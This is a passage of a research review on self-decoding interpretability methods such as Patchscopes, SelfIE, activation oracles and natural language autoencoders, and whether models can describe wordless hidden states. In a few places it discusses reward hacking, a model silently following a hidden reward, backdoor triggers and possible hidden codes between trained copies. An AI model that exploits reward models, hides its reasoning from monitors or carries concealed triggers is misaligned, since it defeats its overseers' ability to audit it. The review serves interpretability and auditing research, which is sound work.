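# Whether language models can describe their own hidden states when no word names them

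## How a language model is made to describe its own hidden states

Self-decoding is a technique for studying the inside of a language model. A researcher takes a vector that the model computes while processing a text, inserts it into a second run of the same model, and prompts the model to describe the vector's contents. The technique is useful because it produces ordinary prose from a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly. The idea dates from 2024. Since then, researchers have also begun to train special copies of models to write these descriptions, and they use the descriptions to look for things that a model has computed but left out of its answer.

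It is less clear how widely the method works. Training teaches a language model to produce words, but it does not require every intermediate step to correspond to a word. A model may keep count of something, mark two items as belonging together, or hold half of a sum in a form that no language has a name for. The model can evidently use such states, but this does not show that it can describe them. When one method fails to describe a state, much of the difficulty is in telling whether any other method could.

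### Tokens, layers and the logit lens

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019). It turns each token into a vector and passes the row of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each position by itself. Both parts add their result to what was already there. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write the two steps like this, with MSA for attention:

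$$\hat{h}^{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}, \qquad h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat{h}^{\ell}) + \hat{h}^{\ell}$$

Because each layer only adds to its input, we can think of each position as having a single running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and writes to. A hidden state, or activation, is the value of this vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, written $h_i^{\ell}$. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

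The logit lens, a trick from 2020, applies that last step too early on purpose:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_i^{\ell})$$

There is no guarantee that this should give anything sensible, since the output matrix only ever meets last-layer states in normal use. It often does anyway, probably because a stream that layers only add to tends to keep the same directions meaning the same things. Halfway up the stack one commonly finds a decent guess at the next word. In the early layers the result is often gibberish. The other drawback matters more here: the output is always a ranking of single tokens, so a state whose content takes a sentence to express will show up, at best, as a handful of related words. (The Jacobian lens, a later linear readout that underlies *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also scores one token at a time.)

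### Patching a state into another prompt

To get sentences out of a state, one can let the model do the writing. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a general procedure for this, with a notation that covers most of what came later. On the source side there is a prompt $S$, a position $i$, a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a layer $\ell$, which together pick out the hidden state to inspect. On the target side there is another prompt $T$, a position $i^*$ in it, a model $\mathcal{M}^*$, a layer $\ell^*$, and a mapping function $f$. The procedure then runs:

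1. Run $\mathcal{M}$ on the source prompt and save the state $h_i^{\ell}$.
2. Apply $f$ to it. Within one model $f$ is usually the identity, meaning that it changes nothing. Between two different models the experimenter has to fit a mapping first.
3. Run $\mathcal{M}^*$ on the target prompt as far as layer $\ell^*$.
4. Overwrite the state at position $i^*$ with the saved one, let the run continue from there, and collect the text that the model generates.

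The overwriting step is $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$, where the bar marks states of the target run. In self-decoding proper, $\mathcal{M}^*$ is $\mathcal{M}$ or a trained copy of it. The target run's input does not include the source text, so any information specific to that text must come through the patched vector.

The target prompt determines what kind of description the model produces. To get descriptions of people, places and things, Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote a prompt that begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", describes Samsung in a similar way, and ends with "x". A model that continues the pattern will describe whatever "x" is. They then replaced the hidden state at "x" with the one from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With the state from layer 6, the open model Vicuna 13B produced Diana's name, her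 dates and a remark about her marriage to Prince Charles. With states from earlier layers, it produced other descriptions.

A second prompt is designed to identify the single token that a state stands for. It consists of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, in the form "tok₁ → tok₁; tok₂ → tok₂", and ends in one more token, whose state the experimenter overwrites with the one being studied. The model continues the pattern by repeating the token that the inserted state represents. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this token-identity prompt to predict the model's eventual output token from a state in a middle layer. On four open models, it beat the logit lens from layer 10 upward. It also beat the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer.

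The logit lens is the special case in which $\ell^*$ is the last layer and $f$ is the identity. The only computation left after the patch is the multiplication by $W_U$, so the target prompt has no effect. Patching at an earlier layer lets the prompt influence the output, but it also means the model can add information that was not in the patched hidden state.

The layers after the patch can supply information that the patched state lacks. In another experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the target prompt "The largest city in x" and replaced the state for "x" with the state for "States" in "United States". A state that meant only "United States" would be enough to produce "New York City" here, because the later layers can supply the city. Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that the information can be decoded from the state through the later computation, not that the state contains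 it. On tasks of this kind, patching the open model GPT-J produced a country's currency in 51% of cases, compared with 18% for a linear classifier trained on the same states. Patching required no training and was significantly more accurate on six of twelve such tasks. The scoring was generous, however, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared within twenty tokens for any choice of target layer.

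The patching method can also cause a bad description. When the patch goes in at a late layer, the early layers have already processed the "x" as a plain letter, and later tokens can still attend to those early states. Vicuna 13B started to write about variables and placeholders when it was given the state for "Paris Hilton" from layer 7 onward. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. Because the method causes the error, the bad description is not evidence of a flaw in the state.

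### SelfIE's version

Chen, Vondrick and Mao arrived at nearly the same method at the same time. A chat model can summarize a message when asked, so they put the hidden state where the message would be. One of their prompts is a placeholder followed by "Please repeat the previous message". In most experiments, on the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the placeholder fills the user's turn and the reply already begins with a promise to summarize the message. They repeat the placeholder five times and overwrite all five copies with the hidden state at layer 3, whatever layer the state came from. This relies on their hypothesis that the residual stream uses roughly the same code throughout the stack. Inserting the state this early leaves few layers in which the placeholder can contaminate the computation and many in which the model can elaborate on the state.

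Elaboration is the problem that Chen and colleagues take more trouble over. Suppose the model describes a state with the sentence "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The state may hold all of that, or it may hold only Mount Everest, with the rest following because sentences about Mount Everest tend to go that way. So they give each generated token $t_i$ a relevancy score:

$$\mathrm{rel}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

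Here $I$ is the prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the text generated so far, and $h$ is the inserted state. The second term is the probability of the same token when the placeholder is left unchanged. If "tourist" is about as likely without the state, given the words before it, the score is near zero and the word is probably padding. But a high score does not show that the state held the information in the word. With the largest-city prompt, "New York" would score high even if the state held only "United States", because the output depends on the state and later layers could have supplied the city.

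Chen and colleagues tested the method on short synthetic game worlds, where the correct answers are known. A text might establish, for example, that a door is open. They inserted the hidden state from the last mention of the object and had the model choose between the true condition and a false one. It chose correctly in 60% to 80% of cases, about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. The low end of that range is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

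| Method | Target prompt | Where the state goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Has no effect | Last layer |
| Token identity (Patchscopes) | Random tokens, each repeated | Same layer as the source |
| Entity description (Patchscopes) | Three names with descriptions, then "x" | Same layer as the source |
| Attribute extraction (Patchscopes) | A phrase such as "The largest city in x" | Every layer in turn |
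| SelfIE | Placeholder and a request to repeat or summarize | Layer 3 |

### What training adds

None of the methods in the table changes the model's weights, so the model has to interpret a vector in an unfamiliar place. Trained verbalizers address this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on hidden states paired with text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four models on about a million examples each. The copies learned to answer questions about a conversation's system prompt, to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and to predict the words before or after the point where the states came from. The resulting activation oracle takes one or more states and answers a question about them, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracles did better than untrained patching, by amounts that varied between tasks. When the researchers taught open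 models facts about fictional people and then gave the oracle only the states for a person's name, it got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for the untrained model. On yes-or-no classification, the untrained models were close to chance, which Karvonen and colleagues attributed more to sensitivity to prompt format than to any basic inability. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that a plain copy of the model produced nonsense when given a state from a deep layer in place of an input token. They had to fine-tune the copy on summaries before the main training, in which a second model must rebuild the state from the description.

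The details of insertion still matter after training. Karvonen and colleagues add the inserted vector $v_i$ to the placeholder's state $h_i$ instead of overwriting it, and they rescale it first:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors from any layer without tuning. It also discards each vector's length, so this oracle cannot report anything a model might store only in the length. Later designs give the oracle more information about the subject model's states. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), for example, patches the states of every layer of the subject model into the matching layers of the oracle.

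### States with and without a counterpart in language

"Can the model describe its hidden states?" is really too coarse a question, because states stand in quite different relations to language.

Some hidden states can be described with a single token, while others need a phrase. If a model is about to write "rabbit" and the state at that point favours the token "rabbit", that token sums up the relevant content, and the logit lens is usually enough. No single token means "Diana, Princess of Wales" or "the wife of the Prince of Wales", but both are stock English expressions that appear many times in the model's training data. Whether a state needs a phrase depends partly on the tokenizer, since a rare word split into four tokens is effectively a phrase for the logit lens.

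Some states have no name but can be described exactly in a sentence. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model keeps a running count of characters by adding up the lengths of the tokens, and represents the count as a position on a curved surface in the space of hidden states. No word means "43 characters into this line", but the phrase is a complete description, and anyone can check it by counting. Arguments about wordless states therefore go wrong when they infer from the lack of a name that a state can't be described.

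The hardest states to put into words are those identified only by their role inside the model. Suppose a model reading about several people and their belongings attaches an arbitrary mark to its state for Anna and the same mark to its state for her bicycle, so that later layers can match the two. The mark means only "same item as that one", and any other mark would have worked. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to each other, describes something similar. Earlier layers write to small subspaces of the residual stream that later layers read from, and the model uses one such channel to suppress particular items in its context. An outside observer can say something in English about what this channel does, but that describes its function in a mechanism, and it took an analysis of the mechanism to find that function.

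Self-decoding may fare differently on these states, because a model turns states into words in ways it learned from predicting text. For "rabbit", it uses the output matrix itself. For Diana, it uses whatever process produces descriptions of famous people, which its training data calls for constantly. The model also learned to use the character count, but to predict a line break. Very little text would have trained it to turn the same count into the words "forty-three", so an untrained reader might fail on a state that the model uses with great precision. Fine-tuning could teach the model to do this if somebody knows the right answers to train on, which is easy for character counts but not for arbitrary marks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that question-answering verbalizers can only learn from cases where researchers can establish what the state encodes.

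Patching also makes the marks hard to describe, regardless of the model's vocabulary, because it removes a state from its surroundings. This helps when the content lies in the state itself, but it loses any content that is a relation to another state. A reader given only Anna's state has no second state whose mark it could match to hers. Oracles that accept many states at once could in principle compare two of them, so this is a limit of single-state decoding and perhaps not of self-decoding in general.

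### What a fluent description leaves open

We can't tell from the output alone which states language can describe and which it can't, because a model can write a good description without basing it on the state.

In the Diana example, her name was in the source prompt, so the hidden state only had to preserve it. Her dates and marriage were not in the prompt, but the model could supply them once the name appeared. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how much of the success in earlier evaluations could be explained this way. Using six kinds of factual question from those evaluations, they compared verbalizers with the same model answering from the input text, without access to hidden states. On Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model and a trained verbalizer both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. Li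 and colleagues then used a separate model to rebuild the input text from the hidden states. Answers based on the rebuilt text came close to the trained verbalizer's performance on most of the questions. In tests where the verbalizer had knowledge that the inspected model lacked, the verbalizer tended to answer from its own knowledge.

An oracle can give a correct answer about a wordless state without reading that state. Suppose an oracle, given the states from a line of text, reports that the line is 43 characters long. It may have read the count from the curved surface, or it may have recovered the words of the line and worked out the length itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this text-inversion problem among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate.

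Karvonen and colleagues report results that text inversion cannot explain. They used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. From prompts that did not contain the word, their oracle recovered it in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is evidence that the oracle reads something from the state. But the secrets were words like "gold", "moon" and "cloud", so the result does not show that the oracle can describe states that no word names.

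Fluent descriptions can also be vague or wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. The autoencoder descriptions of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can get the theme of a text right but invent details, with both stated in the same assured prose. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may report that the text mentions a particular king when it does not.

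A poor description is not conclusive either. The cause may be the placeholder, the prompt format or the layer where the state is inserted, and a trained reader can have gaps of its own. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) introduces the term AO-verbalizability for an oracle's ability to turn information that a state represents into the intended answer, and documents fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Showing that a state cannot be described would require independent evidence of what it represents, from probes or from interventions on the model, and more than one adequately trained reader would have to fail to describe it.

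## The view that descriptions can reach states that have no word

English has no word for being 43 characters into a line, yet that phrase exactly describes the corresponding state in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An optimist about self-decoding can argue from this case that a sentence can combine ordinary words to describe things nobody has named, so a missing name should be a problem only for tools that answer with a single token or a label from a list. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) set out to replace such tools with a reader that answers in prose. They object that a probe that outputs a number or a single token is limited in the range of behaviour it can capture.

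Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar complaint about sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. The dictionary can be very large, but a researcher can only describe a state by listing entries, and somebody has to work out what each entry means. A list also lacks the grammar of a sentence. "The user thinks the assistant is Russian" and "the assistant thinks the user is Russian" contain the same words, so a list of entries for "user", "assistant" and "Russian" would fit both.

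### Content that a linear probe misses

The second argument for the view concerns the reader's power. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and compares it with a threshold. Suppose that a model stores two yes-or-no facts, $a$ and $b$, along two separate directions, so that $h = a\,u + b\,v$ with $a$ and $b$ each 0 or 1. A probe can read either fact. It can't read whether exactly one of them is true. Its score has the form

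$$s = \alpha a + \beta b + c,$$

and it would have to be negative when both facts are false ($c$) or both true ($\alpha+\beta+c$), and positive in the two mixed cases ($\alpha+c$ and $\beta+c$). But the first pair of scores adds up to $\alpha+\beta+2c$ and so does the second pair, and the same number can't be both negative and positive.

A network with a single nonlinear layer can solve this problem, and a verbalizer has dozens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that a verbalizer may in principle reach information that linear probes and sparse autoencoders miss. But with those layers, the verbalizer may itself compute that exactly one of the two facts is true, which is the same problem as with the largest-city prompt. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and they can't trace a description back to a particular part of the state.

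### How a natural language autoencoder works

Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is the most developed attempt to act on this view. It uses two modified copies of the model under study, while the original stays frozen. One copy, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a hidden state. A training step goes like this:

1. Run the original model on a text and save the hidden state $h_\ell$ at one token. For the Claude models in the main evaluations, layer $\ell$ lies about two-thirds of the way up. Scale the state to length one.
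2. Give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the state (multiplied by a constant) in place of one token's embedding. Sample a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the description, and nothing else, to the reconstructor. This copy stops after layer $\ell$, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its last hidden state into a guess at the original.
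4. Measure the squared distance between the guess and the original, and update both copies to reduce it.

Averaged over many states and descriptions, that distance is the reconstruction loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h_\ell}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h_\ell)}\left[\lVert h_\ell - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, which compares the loss with that of always guessing the average state $\bar h_\ell$:

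$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\ell - \bar h_\ell\rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means that the descriptions are no help at all, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

Before this training, the researchers gave both copies a warm start on summaries of text. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the states, and the reconstructor to produce the states from the summaries. The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. However, the descriptions therefore begin as one model's guesses about what another model's states contain, and the researchers accept that this introduces biases they did not measure.

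The main training uses reinforcement learning, because the verbalizer picks discrete words and gradients can't pass back through them. Each description gets a reward of $-\lVert h_\ell - AR(z)\rVert^2$, and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. For the open models, the algorithm samples several descriptions of the same state and compares their rewards. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the verbalizer's current descriptions.

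FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of training on sixteen GPUs.

### Why reconstruction can reward unlabelled content

Nobody tells the verbalizer what a state contains. To see why it might describe the contents anyway, consider the best possible reconstructor. Given a description $z$, it would output the average of all the states that could have led to $z$, and the loss that remained would be the spread of those states around their average:

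$$\mathcal{L}_{\min} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h_\ell - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z]\rVert^2\right]$$

So the more precisely a description narrows down the state, the more reward it earns. If two lines of text produce different states only because one is 12 characters long and the other is 43, a description that omits the length leaves the reconstructor to produce something between the two states. A description that conveys the length in any usable form removes that error, even if no researcher knew the model was counting characters.

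This incentive may not work, because the verbalizer has to write something about the length by chance before training can reinforce it, and the warm start makes some kinds of remark much more likely than others. The reward also depends on how much of a state's variance the description captures. An arbitrary mark that links Anna to her bicycle may account for very little of that variance, and then describing it would barely raise the score, however much the model relies on it.

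The descriptions have revealed things that researchers weren't looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In five such transcripts, covering five languages, the descriptions referred to the reply's language long before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and then found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with replies left in the original language. They argue that nobody would have thought to ask a question-answering tool about this.

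A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training. It developed dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, reports that an automated auditor with an NLA identified the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had entries for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA could express that idea as a phrase, which is an advantage of sentences over a fixed dictionary. But the model had learned about reward-model errors from documents in English, so the language already had a phrase for the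 idea.

### Tests for a hidden code

High reconstruction scores would mean little if the two copies had developed a private code. The loss doesn't require the text to make sense, and in some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rewrote finished descriptions in various ways, gave the new versions to the reconstructor, and measured how much FVE fell.

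Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. If the descriptions had relied on a code that depended on exact wording or order, these changes would have lowered FVE much more. Removing contradictory claims or compressing the whole description to two or three sentences did lower FVE substantially, and this loss may have grown late in training. Since both rewrites delete content, the researchers expected a loss and do not treat it as clear evidence of a code.

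These tests are good evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on the text's meaning, but they can't rule out a code that itself works through meaning. If the verbalizer always included a made-up king to signal a certain style of chronicle, the king would still appear in a French translation, and the reconstructor could still use that detail. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the descriptions do contain false details, at a roughly constant rate throughout training.

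### Changing the state by editing its description

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the second line begins, the NLA's descriptions already mention a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two vectors, and added it to the model's state at the line break:

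$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

At strengths $\alpha$ of 0.5 and above, the model no longer wrote "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the overall success rate at roughly 50%. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the state outright with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, although the same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA at a different layer.

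The edit in this experiment mentioned mice repeatedly, so it might have made the word "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a token at the end of the formula and added the resulting vector to the model's state at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number. The edit had not introduced any number or the word "odd".

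The experiment supports the claim that the description captured something the model was using, but it is weaker evidence that the edit conveyed the idea of a penalty. Without the system prompt, Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number, so an edit that only made the reward less clear would also make odd answers more likely. The researchers also report that small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and that the effect does not seem to replicate on the public version of the model. "Rabbit" and "reward" are both ordinary words, and nobody in these experiments has yet edited the description of a state with no name and obtained the predicted change.

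### Readers that learn from known answers

Question-answering verbalizers need known answers to train on. To produce these, Pan and colleagues put an instruction before a conversation, such as one to bring quantum mechanics into the next reply, and had GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the model to give those answers when it received hidden states from the conversation. The abstract of *LatentQA* describes the data as "pseudo-labeled". The answers are true of the instruction, and the method assumes that the instruction left a matching trace in the hidden states.

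The case for these readers depends on how well they generalise beyond such data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists this generalisation as a limitation of LatentQA. Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve it by making the training more varied. In their context-prediction task, which takes 1 to 20 consecutive tokens, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens on either side. The text itself supplies the answers, so the number of possible examples is unlimited. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle did best with the full mixture of tasks. Variety helped even when they kept the amount of data fixed at 400,000 examples.

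The oracle also worked on kinds of input absent from its training. Karvonen and colleagues trained it only on states from the unmodified model, but it could answer questions about fine-tuned versions. They also gave it the difference between a fine-tuned model's state and the original's, a vector that neither model computes. An auditing program that used the oracle's answers could usually identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. Other gains were small. On models that followed a secret instruction encoded in their prompts, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal states. On facts about fictional people, the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%, well above those for the open models, but the more varied training made no measurable difference to its score.

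In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English labels for sparse autoencoder features, then had it describe whole hidden states, for which no labels exist. To score a description, they had a second model use it to predict where in a text the vector would be active, and correlated the predictions with the real pattern. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the trained model scored 50 on whole states. Untrained SelfIE scored 43, even with the best of five attempts, and copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 39. For features held out of training, the model's descriptions scored slightly higher than the reference labels (about 45 against 43), so the quality of the labels evidently did not limit what the model could learn. Using the same model to describe the states also helped a great deal, since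 one built from Qwen3-8B scored only 21 on Llama's whole states.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer unprompted descriptions as evidence because a question hints at its own answer. An oracle asked whether the user is Russian, for example, can guess from the question. When they turned their verbalizer into a question-answering oracle, rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by about ten percentage points. NLA training did prepare the model to answer questions, but training it to reproduce the tokens that came before a state was simpler, took less compute, and often worked about as well.

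### Supplying the missing words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should coin words for machines' concepts, because people and machines divide up the world differently. One of their examples is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and the program may have recognised a general pattern that human players had no concept of. They also cite work on the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts and taught them to four top grandmasters.

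Despite their paper's title, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim agree that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They argue that people can't easily think with such descriptions or build new concepts from them. Without the word "house", people could still explain what a house is every time, but they would struggle to form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

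Researchers can coin a word for a model by adding a new token to its vocabulary and training only that token's embedding. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the new word with one response that fits the intended meaning and one that does not. In one experiment, the open model Gemma supplied the meaning by scoring its own responses, and they trained the new word to represent whatever separated the best from the worst. When the prompt asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma later scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones.

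Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked Gemma what its new words meant. Gemma could often define them, even though the training had not included any definitions. To check a definition, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the word's effect it reproduced. A score of 0% means the model behaves as it does by default, and 100% means it behaves like the training examples.

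| What the new word asks for | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The gap between the last two columns supports the view that sentences can describe states that single words can't. A long description recovered most of the effect of a learned vector, while even the best single synonym recovered well under half. To get the long descriptions, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues gave Gemma a questionnaire and had a stronger model, Gemini, summarise the answers. The "like" row is a failure, and the researchers suspect that Gemini may have noticed Gemma using "like" a lot. If so, the summary reflected Gemma's behaviour rather than its own account of the concept.

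Some of the synonyms were what Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, which work on models but make no sense to people. For the one-sentence word, Gemma gave "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. These synonyms are a problem for self-decoding because they show that a model's description can have the right effect and still not inform a human reader. An NLA's reconstructor could in principle reward such words too.

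In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught Mistral 7B a token for child-friendly answers. When they asked what the token meant, the model sometimes produced the made-up words "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and it explained the latter as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues' explanation is that the model was trying to output the new token but had never learned how, so the words may not be its own names for the concept. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) addresses this gap by training the token's row in the output matrix as well as its input embedding.

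This research bears on hidden states only indirectly. A new word's embedding is an input that researchers have optimised to produce a behaviour, whereas a hidden state is something the model computes itself. Most of the concepts, such as brevity and flattery, already had names. Models also cannot always describe learned vectors when asked. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that learned input vectors improved object detection in a model that handles images and text. When asked directly what the vectors meant, the model tended to treat them as the nearest ordinary token, usually the blank space from which training had started. When it described objects in a picture with the vectors active, however, it mentioned distinguishing details that it otherwise omitted, and a summary of those descriptions worked as a written prompt. The vectors' content could be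 put into words, but only by observing how they affected the model's output in their usual context.

### Information that may be unverbalizable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that every state has a description. Their concern, which they call speculative, is that models may encode some information in a form the models can't introspect on or express in language. Their example is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when a particular trigger appears. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though mechanistic methods can detect it. The researchers are uncertain whether an NLA would find safety-relevant information held in this form. They say this does not appear to have been an obstacle in their audits so far. However, an audit would reveal such an omission only if another method found what the descriptions left out.

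## The view that descriptions return only what was already close to words

A sceptic about self-decoding can accept that many of the descriptions are right. The planned rhyme, the secret word and the language of the coming reply all have names in English, and in many other tests the answer was in the text the model was reading or followed from it. On the sceptic's view, a verbalizer recovers roughly what a passage was about, adds details typical of such passages, and produces a fluent description. If the hidden state also holds something that language can't express, the description omits it, and readers can't tell from the description that anything is missing.

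The evidence comes from researchers who mostly make narrower claims, about particular benchmarks or particular verbalizers, so the sceptic has to do some generalising.

### Answers that need no hidden state

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They object that the questions in earlier evaluations didn't require privileged information. A typical question mentions a product and asks for the company behind it, which a model can answer from the text alone. This is why the text-only model could match the trained verbalizer on Llama 3.1 8B. On Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 68%, compared with 61% for the verbalizer and 27% for Patchscopes.

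A tie doesn't show that the verbalizer didn't use the states, because it may have read from them an answer that the inspected model had already computed. The score would be the same either way, so it isn't evidence for the optimist. At most, a test of this kind measures whether information about the input was lost as it passed through the layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly concede that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on all five tests they used to track their autoencoders during training, so they use the scores only to compare one autoencoder with another.

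The states hold enough of the input text for the sceptic's explanation to work. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues rebuilt the input from the states of every token at layer 15, the result was close to word for word (95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap). With a single state, the best score was 13. The errors kept the topic and the sentence structure but replaced details with other plausible ones. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and a release date in May 2003 came back as one in September 2003.

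### Fictional people and mismatched knowledge

In ordinary factual tests, the verbalizer and the inspected model both contain the tested facts, so an answer could have come from either one. To separate the two sources, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each one a home country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. They trained the inspected model, but not the verbalizer, on about 36,000 short biographies and interviews.

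The facts came in three versions. In the plain version they fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the shuffled version he came from France and liked skiing. The fantasy version used invented people, places and sports, such as Gravos Brixuna, who came from Veloria and played Zephyrball. The verbalizer, trained on the LatentQA data to answer questions, received the hidden states for "My name is" followed by the person's name, and had to give the person's country.

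| What the inspected model had learned | Facts used to mark the answers | Correct countries |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | The same facts | 72% |
| Shuffled facts | The shuffled facts | 3% |
| Shuffled facts | The facts that fit the names | 94% |
| Fantasy facts | The fantasy facts | 0% |

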